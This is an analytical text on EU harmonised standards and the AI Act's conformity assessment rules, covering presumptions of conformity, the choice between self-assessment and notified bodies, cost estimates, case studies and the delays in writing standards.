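People have to buy harmonised standards, which is odd if the standards are part of EU law. Standards organisations own the copyright and earn a significant part of their income from sales. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal and technical documents online, and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, to protect the copyright holders' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

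The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 and annulled the Commission's refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires, and they may need a standard to check whether a product complies. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark.

The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC read the judgment more narrowly. *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), their statement issued the same day, says the Court did not question their copyright. The case was about the Commission's duty to disclose documents it held, not about whether anyone may republish a standard or whether its owners may charge for it. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would go further by guaranteeing free access.

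### What a presumption proves

A presumption of conformity is evidence of compliance only if the product follows the cited standard, which a certificate does not guarantee. Implants filled with industrial silicone did not conform to their approved design, despite TÜV's certification. The presumption also ends when the standard is no longer cited, so two identical lawnmowers could have had different legal positions if the manufacturer had sold one in August 2013 and the other in September.

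The presumption works mainly against public authorities. An authority can overcome it by proving that the product breaches the law's own requirements or does not follow the standard. Evidence that a safer design exists, or that a newer standard requires more, is not enough on its own while the older standard still has legal effect.

A customer's contract claim depends instead on whether the seller delivered what it promised or what national sales law implies. Stone may be good enough to enter the Irish market and still make a poor base for a floor, and *James Elliott* leaves that judgement to the national court.

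The reasoning in *James Elliott* suggests that a presumption of conformity would not settle an injury claim either, although the case did not involve one. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injury or property damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A court can consider compliance with a standard when deciding whether a product was defective, but the presumption does not bind it. By the same logic, a company whose recruitment software follows every cited AI standard could still lose a claim brought by a client or a rejected applicant under another law.

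### Do private bodies make law?

Critics object that the New Approach lets private organisations write rules with the force of law, without the safeguards that apply to legislation. The court rulings support part of this objection. The Court of Justice has said that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and the General Court acknowledged in the lawnmower case that other ways of proving compliance are "more onerous", which may mean that a small company can't afford them. A consumer injured by a product that met a weak standard had no vote on that standard and may not have known it existed.

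Judicial control is also weaker than it appears. A company or campaign group that wants to challenge a citation directly must satisfy strict rules on who may bring a case. It can instead raise the issue in a national court and hope that the court refers it to Luxembourg, but that requires a suitable dispute and takes several years. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask whether judges have the skills to review a standard's technical content, and how strictly they should review it. The Court did not answer these questions in *James Elliott*, because it ruled on the standard's legal effect without assessing whether its sulphur limits were sensible.

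Defenders reply that nobody has to use a harmonised standard and that the Commission decides whether to cite it. The second point is stronger, because a private committee cannot give its own text legal effect. But the Court relied on the Commission's control when it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The more responsibility the Commission has for a standard, the harder it is to argue that the standard is a private document outside the courts' jurisdiction.

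Most providers of high-risk AI will have more freedom than toymakers to depart from a standard, because doing so will not oblige them to pay a notified body. They would still have to work out for themselves what a broadly worded legal requirement means. People have raised the objection again over AI standards, whose drafters must deal with matters such as discrimination as well as measurements.

The legal scholar Harm Schepel warned after *Fra.bo* that judicial scrutiny was more likely to "paralyse" European standardisation than to strengthen its integrity. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen accept that private standard-setting could become as cumbersome as the public regulation it was meant to replace, but they welcome the rulings because people affected by private bodies can now enforce their interests in court. Schepel was partly right, as the Commission itself says that court rulings have helped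 to slow standards down. These delays weaken the defenders' claim that standards are optional, because a company can't choose the easier route of following a standard until that standard exists.

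## 2020 to 2024: why lawmakers let most high-risk providers assess themselves

The European Commission initially leaned towards outside assessment. Its White Paper of February 2020, which set out ideas for a future AI law, called for an "objective, prior conformity assessment" of high-risk applications. Assessors might test or inspect a system and check its algorithms and training data. If the data fell short, the company might have to retrain the system before selling it. The Commission suggested that notified bodies do this work, because independent assessment would increase trust and ensure objectivity.

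The White Paper also acknowledged that a check before sale does not suit some requirements, such as the duty to give users adequate information. It added that a system that keeps learning after release may need repeated assessments.

The White Paper proposed that an application should normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky, but it treated recruitment and remote biometric identification as high-risk in every sector. Fourteen months later, the Commission proposed an outside assessor for only one of these, remote biometric identification.

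Respondents to the public consultation in between did not clearly favour either method. A combination of checks before and after release had 62% support, while 28% supported outside assessment of high-risk applications and 21% supported self-assessment. Businesses preferred self-assessment to outside assessment. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, also analysed the written answers. On how to assess compliance, 32 respondents, including car makers as well as campaign groups, favoured independent assessment, and 29 wanted to avoid overly burdensome procedures.

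### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, divided high-risk systems into three groups. AI in products that already needed an outside assessment would go through that assessment. Remote biometric identification would need assessment by a notified body unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Providers of the other listed systems would assess themselves.

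The Commission had considered using one assessment method for all systems. It rejected internal checks for all of them because that would disrupt existing procedures for products such as medical devices. It also rejected outside assessment for all of them because regulation was at an early stage, the technology was changing quickly and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The proposal's preamble gave a further reason to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", which was that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other kinds of risk.

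Renda and colleagues had reported, based on interviews and a workshop, that suitably qualified notified bodies were "in extremely short supply". Those that certified medical devices rarely if ever carried out type examinations of products containing software, because they lacked expertise, could not test software exhaustively and feared the legal consequences of missing a defect. Instead, they usually reviewed the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation.

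The shortage was a good reason not to require thousands of outside assessments at once. It is a weaker argument for a permanent exemption, because testing companies have little reason to train AI assessors if the law creates almost no demand for them. Notified bodies told the researchers that they needed clear requirements and test procedures, and providers assessing their own systems need them too. In 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be ready within three to four years, which proved far too optimistic.

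The Commission accepted that notified bodies would protect fundamental rights more effectively than providers' own internal checks, but thought internal checks could work if market surveillance authorities investigated systematically after release. Yet it estimated that each member state would need only 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision, depending on its existing arrangements. For comparison, it noted that data protection authorities in small member states usually had 20 to 60 staff.

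### What an assessment would cost

The estimates below assume an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Item | Estimated cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the AI requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system (Commission) | Every high-risk provider |
| Notified body's review of the documentation | €3,000–7,500 per system (Commission) | Providers that use a notified body |
| Type examination by an outside body | €16,800–23,000 per system (Renda and colleagues) | Nobody under the proposal's own procedures, which did not include it |
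| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year (Renda and colleagues) | High-risk providers that do not already have one |

The two figures for outside assessment differ because they cover different work. Renda and colleagues priced an examination of the product itself, while the Commission priced one to two and a half days of reading documents. The Commission expected a notified body to charge a further €1,000–2,000 a day to audit the provider's quality management system, and to carry out a shorter audit every year.

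Critics focused on the cost of that quality management system, which the Commission had left out of its totals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in 2021 that a small business could pay up to €400,000 to bring one high-risk product into compliance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that including the cost of setting up the system would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had one. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's cost study, said only a company starting from nothing would pay the full amount, and later products would cost less.

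Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, put the cost of a quality management system at €400,000 or more and objected that the Commission's calculations assumed a wage of only €32 an hour. He added that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, had initially rejected the analysis over high compliance costs. The board accepted a revised version in an opinion that the European Commission (2021) issued alongside the proposal. Renda and colleagues called their own estimates tentative and had excluded outside legal advice, for which they found hourly rates of €250 to €1,600.

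This dispute matters for the Act's total burden but has little bearing on who should do the assessment, because a high-risk provider needs a quality management system even if it assesses itself. Self-assessment saves the provider the notified body's fees and any wait for an appointment. The Commission estimated that the document review would add 2% to 5% to the cost of developing a system.

The Commission calculated that outside assessment of every AI system in the EU would cost between €1 billion and €3 billion in 2025. It expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, so sending all of those to a notified body would have cost roughly €50 million to €450 million, compared with about €100 million for the Commission's narrower plan. That cost is significant, but the shortage of assessors is a stronger argument for self-assessment, and it could also have pushed fees well above these estimates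 in the first years.

### The case for outside assessors

The EU's data protection authorities drew the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity. In their Joint Opinion 5/2021 of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to generally require outside assessment of high-risk AI. They acknowledged that data protection law did not require this even for high-risk uses of personal data, but argued that nobody yet fully understood AI's risks and that outside assessment would strengthen legal certainty and confidence.

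In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the combination of self-assessment and harmonised standards. They feared that standards organisations with little experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules, and that companies would then check their own compliance in private. Even providers of biometric systems could avoid a notified body once standards were available. The scholars also objected that the draft gave people harmed by a system no way to complain to a market surveillance authority.

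BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also objected to the reliance on self-assessment. In November 2021, a joint statement by more than 100 civil society groups focused on the organisations using AI. It called for them to assess the effects of any high-risk system on fundamental rights before deployment and publish the results. A provider can test recruitment software thoroughly without knowing how a particular employer will use its scores, so an outside assessment of the provider would not fully address this concern.

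The critics' argument for independent assessment is strong where a requirement calls for judgement, because a company that has spent months on a product has an interest in deciding that its remaining errors are acceptable. But a notified body also has a commercial interest, since the provider chooses and pays it. The PIP case also showed that independence does not guarantee a thorough examination.

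### Why biometric identification was different

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The White Paper warned that its use in public places could affect privacy, dignity, freedom of assembly and protection from discrimination. The Commission cited these particularly high risks to fundamental rights when it proposed an outside assessor.

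The severity of the risks does not fully explain why remote biometric identification was treated differently. Biased recruitment software can also violate fundamental rights, and the White Paper had placed it in the same "always high-risk" group. But outside assessment was easier to arrange for remote biometric identification. The category was narrow, and the Commission presumed that suppliers would already have a quality management system, because no customer would risk its reputation on such a controversial product without proper quality control.

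The proposal separately banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for certain serious purposes, and normally required a judge or independent authority to approve each use in advance. This approval is distinct from the notified body's assessment of the system itself. The data protection authorities thought both safeguards insufficient and called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in publicly accessible spaces.

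### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023. The final Act kept the Commission's basic division but extended the possibility of outside assessment to the whole area of biometrics, which now includes emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity. The 2021 proposal had listed emotion recognition as high-risk only in policing and migration, where providers would have assessed themselves.

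Lawmakers also amended the preamble to say that it is important to develop an adequate system of outside assessment. The preamble still says that the scope of outside assessment should be limited at first because of certifiers' current experience. Lawmakers therefore presented self-assessment as a starting point, and they kept the Commission's power to move other areas to notified bodies later.

The final Act gives providers more discretion in one respect than the proposal did. The Commission had considered letting each provider judge its own system's risk under general criteria, but decided this would create too much legal uncertainty and cost. Parliament and the Council nevertheless added the Article 6 exemption, which leaves that judgement to the provider. Parliament had wanted the provider to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object, but lawmakers left this check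 out of the final text.

Parliament secured a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission had rejected this as unnecessary because users of high-risk AI would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway. The duty covers public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring. They carry out the assessment themselves and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The final Act also lets people complain to that authority, which answers one of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objections.

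### Self-certifying an emotion recognition system

Published trials of self-assessment are scarce. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took one system through a full cycle of assessment, improvement and reassessment. The system was part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes in response to a visitor's facial expression, captured by webcam. The researchers used the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works as a long questionnaire covering six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

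The same researchers had previously assessed the installation's original software from the outside and found several shortcomings, which they could not correct because nobody was developing the software any more. For the new study, they rebuilt the model, which sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, starting from their earlier findings. They then assessed the rebuilt model for reliability and fairness.

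The rebuilt model was right about 54% of the time. But further tests showed that it typically gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%, when an even split between the four emotions would give each 25%. Its training images also had no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether it worked equally well for different groups. The researchers enlarged the model, added images and demographic labels, and changed the training method.

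| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in the chosen emotion | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.6 percentage points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.9 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |

The new model passed the reliability and fairness checks, which is good evidence that a structured self-assessment can improve a product. The researchers had the code and the data, so they could investigate a suspicious result and fix its cause. They conclude that a review of documents alone can miss such faults. Outside assessments that consist mainly of reading a provider's file could therefore miss them too.

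The pass is weaker evidence that the system was good enough. The researchers accepted the gaps between groups as reasonable and left the poor result for older people uncorrected, because they could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be sensible for an art project, and they say other uses would require a solution first. A company selling the same model to shops would have a financial reason to be equally lenient. The higher confidence is also not purely an improvement, because a model that is about 79% confident on average but right only 68% of the time is overconfident.

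Autischer and colleagues state several limits. They assessed their own system, which is different from independent certification. They lacked time to cover four of the catalogue's six areas, some of which also carried medium risk. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the Act's conformity assessment or create a presumption of conformity. The researchers also suggest repeating the exercise with a commercially deployed model.

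The Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics, so until the necessary standards or common specifications exist, the provider of a commercial version of this system would need a notified body to assess it. The trial shows how self-assessment can work in practice, but on a system whose provider could not yet choose to self-assess.

### Inspecting heart valves and pacemakers

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines software that looks for defects during the production of Class III medical devices, the highest risk class, which includes heart valves and pacemakers. Manufacturers of these devices already have strict validation procedures, and human inspectors do most of the defect detection today. The paper is a technical analysis without a factory trial, and it covers only models that stay unchanged after release.

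The researchers assume that the inspection software would be high-risk because it acts as a safety component in manufacturing. They acknowledge that this is an inference. It is open to doubt because the software checks the heart valve but is not part of it.

Their account shows how much evidence a serious test can require. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically want 95% confidence that a method detects at least 99% of defects. If software detects exactly 99%, its chance of catching every one of *n* defective parts is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. This chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299:

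*n* ≥ ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The manufacturer therefore has to test the software on 299 defective parts, and the software has to detect all of them. Good practice is for defective parts to make up between a quarter and a half of the test sample, so the full sample needs roughly 600 to 1,200 parts. A heart valve maker that produces few defective valves may not have 299 of them, but it can create artificial defects.

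Zanon Diaz and colleagues identify this shortage of defects as a practical obstacle to validation. Assessment by a notified body would not remove it. The example supports the view that self-assessment works better with a precise test. An engineer can check whether the software missed any of 299 defects, whereas the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider decides what that means.

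Neither study recorded what the assessment cost or how many hours it took, so neither can confirm the 2021 estimates. The studies also did not have a provider and an independent assessor judge the same system separately. Such a comparison would show how often companies pass systems that an outsider would fail, and therefore how much protection the Commission gave up when it chose internal control.

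## 2024: the assessment procedures of the AI Act, step by step

Article 43 of the final Act sets out three assessment procedures: internal control under Annex VI, examination by a notified body under Annex VII and, for products such as medical devices, the procedure in the product's safety law.

These procedures are already law, but no provider has to complete one yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the official text, shows that lawmakers postponed the classification rules, the requirements and the providers' duties. They did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Articles 40 to 49, which has applied since 2 August 2026. In principle, a provider preparing for December 2027 could therefore ask a notified body to assess its system now.

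### What the provider has to show

All three procedures test the system against Articles 9 to 15. The table applies them to software that ranks job applicants.

| Article | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Find out whether the software ranks women lower because past recruits were mostly men |
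| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whether the training data include enough older applicants |
| 11: technical documentation | Write a file on the system before release and keep it up to date | Describe the design, the data and the test results |
| 12: record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | Log each ranking so that someone can investigate a complaint |
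| 13: information for deployers | Supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Warn employers that nobody has tested the software on applications in Polish |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Let a recruiter overrule a ranking |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Stop applicants from hiding text in a CV that instructs the software to rank it first |

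These articles set few measurable limits. Article 9, for example, requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, but the provider chooses them and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. A company that assesses itself therefore sets the criteria and judges whether its system meets them, until an authority disagrees.

Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system with written policies on 13 subjects, including design, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The effort can be proportionate to the company's size. The 2026 amendment lets most small and medium-sized companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before. Small companies, and those slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, can also use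 a shorter form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

### Internal control under Annex VI

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the annex, sets out this short procedure. The recruitment software company first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after release match the documentation.

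The final check can catch mistakes. If the file describes a bias test on 10,000 applications and the engineers ran it on 2,000, the company should notice and either repeat the test or correct the file. The same comparison would have shown that PIP's breast implants differed from their approved design, but PIP already knew that. Internal control can help a company find its own errors, but it offers no protection against a company that intends to deceive.

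Annex VI does not require new tests or a separate assessment report, and the engineers who built the software can also assess it. Article 9 requires testing, and the technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after release and give it to the authorities on request. If rejected applicants complain of discrimination, an inspector can see which groups the provider tested and what it found. This gives the provider a reason to take the assessment seriously, but the inspection is likely to come after employers have used the software on real applicants.

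### The notified body's examination under Annex VII

A provider that uses a notified body applies for two assessments, one of its quality management system and one of the AI system's technical documentation. The provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most lenient.

The notified body audits the quality management system against Article 17 and gives the provider a reasoned decision. It then examines the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's text of Annex VII, its access to the AI system increases in steps:

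- Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider.
- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- If every other reasonable method has failed to settle the question, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including the relevant parameters (the numerical values the model learned in training).

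These powers could correct the main weakness of reviewing documents alone. In the art installation that Autischer and colleagues assessed, the first rebuilt model was barely more confident in its chosen emotion than in the alternatives. The accuracy figure alone did not show this, but further tests did, and a notified body could also demand or run such tests.

But a notified body does not have to run the AI system if the provider's test results satisfy it. It can grant a certificate after reading documents, as TÜV did with PIP's implants. It must then carry out periodic audits, during which it may test the certified system again, and the provider must let it into the premises where development takes place. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits take place or mention unannounced visits, which EU medical device law has required since the PIP scandal. Data and software are easier to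 inspect remotely than silicone gel, but the notified body still has to choose to inspect them.

### The certificate, refusal and appeal

If the AI system meets the requirements, the notified body must issue a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which can include conditions. Under Article 44, the certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five years for a system in an Annex I product. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, each time for up to the same number of years. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

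If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining could be especially difficult for a company that built its product on another company's model, because it may not control that data.

The Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions but does not specify who hears the appeal or how quickly. Notified bodies must report refusals to the notifying authority and to each other, which makes it harder for a provider to hide a failed assessment from its next assessor.

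A company that is refused a certificate it needs cannot lawfully release its system, so the immediate effect is much the same as being refused a licence. Annex VII sets no deadline for the decision, so a slow notified body can delay a launch. Under internal control, no outside body can block or delay the release in this way, because the provider decides whether its own system passes.

The certificate still differs from a state permit. Most notified bodies are not government authorities, and the provider chooses and pays its assessor. The notified body decides whether the system meets the Act's requirements, whereas a medicines regulator would decide whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Authorities can still order a certified system off the market.

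The procedure comes closest to state approval when the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, as it does for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. For this role, member states must choose either their data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. A public authority can therefore block a system's release, although the document it issues is still a certificate of conformity.

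### When a biometric provider can assess itself

The European Commission's text of Article 43 makes a biometric provider's choice of procedure depend on standards and common specifications:

| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| The provider has fully applied cited harmonised standards | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| There are no such standards, but the provider has applied the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses |
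| There are no standards and no common specifications | Notified body |
| Standards exist, but the provider has applied only part of them or none | Notified body |
| Common specifications fill the gap left by missing standards, but the provider has not applied them | Notified body |
| The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction | Notified body for the restricted part |

The article is less clear about an incomplete set of standards. If the Commission cites standards on risk management and data next year but none on human oversight, a provider that follows both could argue that it has applied the harmonised standards that exist. The better reading is that it still needs a notified body, at least for human oversight, because no standard exists for that requirement. The corresponding rule for Annex I products avoids this doubt by expressly requiring standards or common specifications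 that cover all the requirements. This ambiguity could matter in 2027 if standards arrive one at a time.

A provider that can choose either procedure might still pay for a notified body, perhaps because its customers want an outside opinion. Suppliers of police systems also have this choice. The market surveillance authority replaces the notified body only where the Annex VII procedure applies, so as Article 43 is written, a supplier that has applied all the necessary standards can choose internal control and avoid the authority's assessment.

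### An emotion recognition system in December 2026

Suppose a small company has developed camera software that judges from shoppers' faces whether they like a display. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so shops could not use the software to monitor their staff. They could use it on customers, but it would be high-risk under Annex III. In December 2026, the company is planning a January 2028 release and wants to know which procedure to prepare for.

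One European standard, EN 18286, is available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard gained its legal status on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

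The company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still need a notified body. Its choice of procedure depends on standards for Articles 9 to 15, the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, while EN 18286 covers Article 17, in Section 3. The Commission has not cited a standard for any of the Section 2 requirements or adopted common specifications instead, so today the company would have to use Annex VII.

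EN 18286 would still help a company prepare for the audit of its quality management system, although it is unclear how strong a presumption of conformity the standard creates. Under the current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, following a cited standard creates a presumption for the Section 2 requirements and the duties of general-purpose model providers. That sentence does not mention Section 3, which includes the Article 17 rules on quality management. A paragraph added in 2026 refers to a presumption for Section 3, but in connection with new standards that combine the AI Act with product laws. The Commission presumably intended its citation of EN 18286 to have some effect on Article 17, but the wording gives a cautious company less certainty than it might expect.

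The company must then find a suitable notified body. Since the 2026 amendment, the Act has listed codes for the types of AI that each notified body is competent to assess. Emotion recognition and machine learning that processes images and video have separate codes, and the company should look for a body with both. If the company or its corporate group had also developed a general-purpose model underlying the software, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment and would delegate the work to a notified body.

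During the assessment, the notified body could ask how accurate the software is for different groups of shoppers. Autischer and colleagues accepted their model's poor results for older people in an art installation, but a notified body might not accept similar results in a shop. It could run its own test on older faces, decide that the training data were not representative enough and refuse the certificate until the company had retrained the model.

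If the Commission cites standards for all the Section 2 requirements by late 2027 and the company applies them in full, it may choose internal control instead. The company therefore has to decide whether to pay for an outside assessment it may not need or wait for standards that may not be cited before the launch.

### The procedure for products with their own safety laws

For products in Section A of Annex I, the AI assessment becomes part of the product assessment. For example, if software that looks for tumours in hospital scans needs a notified body under medical device law, that body checks it against both the medical requirements and Articles 9 to 15. The manufacturer does not complete Annex VII as a separate procedure, but the notified body has the same powers over data, tests and the model as it would under Annex VII. The rule on retraining also applies.

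The 2026 amendment made this assessment more demanding in one respect. Unlike the original text, the new Article 43(3) applies Annex VII's rules on auditing and monitoring the provider's quality management system to these products. The recitals (explanatory introduction) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) call this a technical correction, because providers already had to have such a system. A manufacturer can build the AI procedures into the quality management system that its product law requires instead of running a second one.

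Other changes aim to avoid duplicate assessments. A system that falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III now follows only the product law's procedure. For instance, medical software that infers a patient's mood from facial expressions would go through the medical device procedure, without a second procedure for biometrics. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Manufacturers therefore do not yet know exactly what the combined assessment will contain.

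Manufacturers that normally follow standards instead of using a notified body could not currently do so for high-risk AI, because no cited standards or common specifications cover the Section 2 requirements. But the rules for these products do not apply until August 2028, which leaves more time for standards to appear.

The supply of assessors was another concern. A body already notified under product law, such as one for medical devices, may assess AI under the Act if its designation included a check of its independence and its competence in AI. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals that this interim power should last 18 months from the amendment's entry into force. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for these products begin. The article itself sets only a deadline for the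 application, not an end date for the power, so a body still waiting for a decision could argue that it may continue to assess AI.

Article 43 does not apply to products in Section B. For machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements to the sector's own regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the standards cited under the AI Act will gain a presumption of conformity with those requirements.

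### Presumptions for local data and cybersecurity

Article 42 contains three narrower presumptions, each covering only part of one requirement. Under the first, if a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the place and circumstances of its intended use, authorities presume that it complies with Article 10(4), which requires the data to take account of those circumstances. For example, a company that sells essay-marking software to Finnish schools could train and test it on essays by Finnish pupils. This presumption is almost circular, since the evidence closely resembles the requirement. Using local essays also does not show that they are free of errors or that teachers marked them fairly.

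Under Article 42, a system is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the document covers, and only if the Official Journal has published the reference of the certification scheme. The document does not show that the system is accurate, since a face recognition system could resist every known cyberattack and still identify the wrong person.

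The third shortcut uses the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the European Parliament and Council explain that they repeated it in the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find. The text uses "deemed" rather than "presumed", which suggests that an authority would have to show that the system failed the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions and could not argue separately that it failed Article 15.

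This rule gives companies little practical help so far. The first European standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. For certain products that the law classes as important or critical, providers must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's own assessment procedure for cybersecurity rather than the AI Act's internal control.

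None of these shortcuts would let the emotion recognition company avoid a notified body. Article 43 makes internal control depend on harmonised standards or common specifications, and a cybersecurity certificate is neither. The certificate would reduce the evidence the company has to provide on cybersecurity.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, states that it complies with the Act and lists any standards the provider used. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. By signing, the provider takes legal responsibility for compliance, whether or not a notified body was involved. If several EU laws require a declaration for the same product, the provider draws up a single one covering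 all of them.

The provider then affixes the CE marking. A system supplied only online can carry a digital marking, as long as customers can find it easily in the interface or through a machine-readable code. If a notified body carried out the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so a buyer of emotion recognition software will be able to see whether an outside body assessed it.

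Providers must also register most Annex III systems in an EU database before release. They enter the system's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, a copy of its declaration, and any certificate from a notified body. The entries are public but do not have to include test results. Someone who suspects that recruitment software treated them unfairly can look up who made it and what the provider declared, but not how it performed for people of their age or sex.

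Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register at national level instead of in the EU database. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Systems that are high-risk only because of an Annex I product law do not need an entry. Registration does not involve approval, so a provider can release a system after completing the entry and its other duties.

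### Starting before the assessment is complete

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority permit early release in exceptional cases to protect public security, health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission counts as justified. If one does, the Commission consults the authority, hears the provider and decides whether the permission can stand.

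In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, for example to find a missing person whose life is in immediate danger. They must request permission during or straight after use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced. For AI in Section A products, only the exceptions in the relevant product law apply.

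The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Most Annex III systems otherwise need no such official finding before release. For example, a provider of AI for managing a power grid could normally assess its own system and start selling it, but if it asks to start early in a crisis, a public authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements.

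## 2023 to 2026: writing the standards that carry the presumption

On 22 May 2023, while Parliament was still settling its position on the proposed AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act on ten subjects by April 2025. The subjects were risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The two-year deadline was ambitious, given that a European standard takes six years on average.

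In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. The Commission circulated a draft of a replacement request in January 2025 but did not adopt it until June, after the first deadline had passed. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) repealed the old request and updated the instructions to match the final Act. It kept the same ten subjects and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The standards organisations had already said in April that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025), and they missed the second deadline as well.

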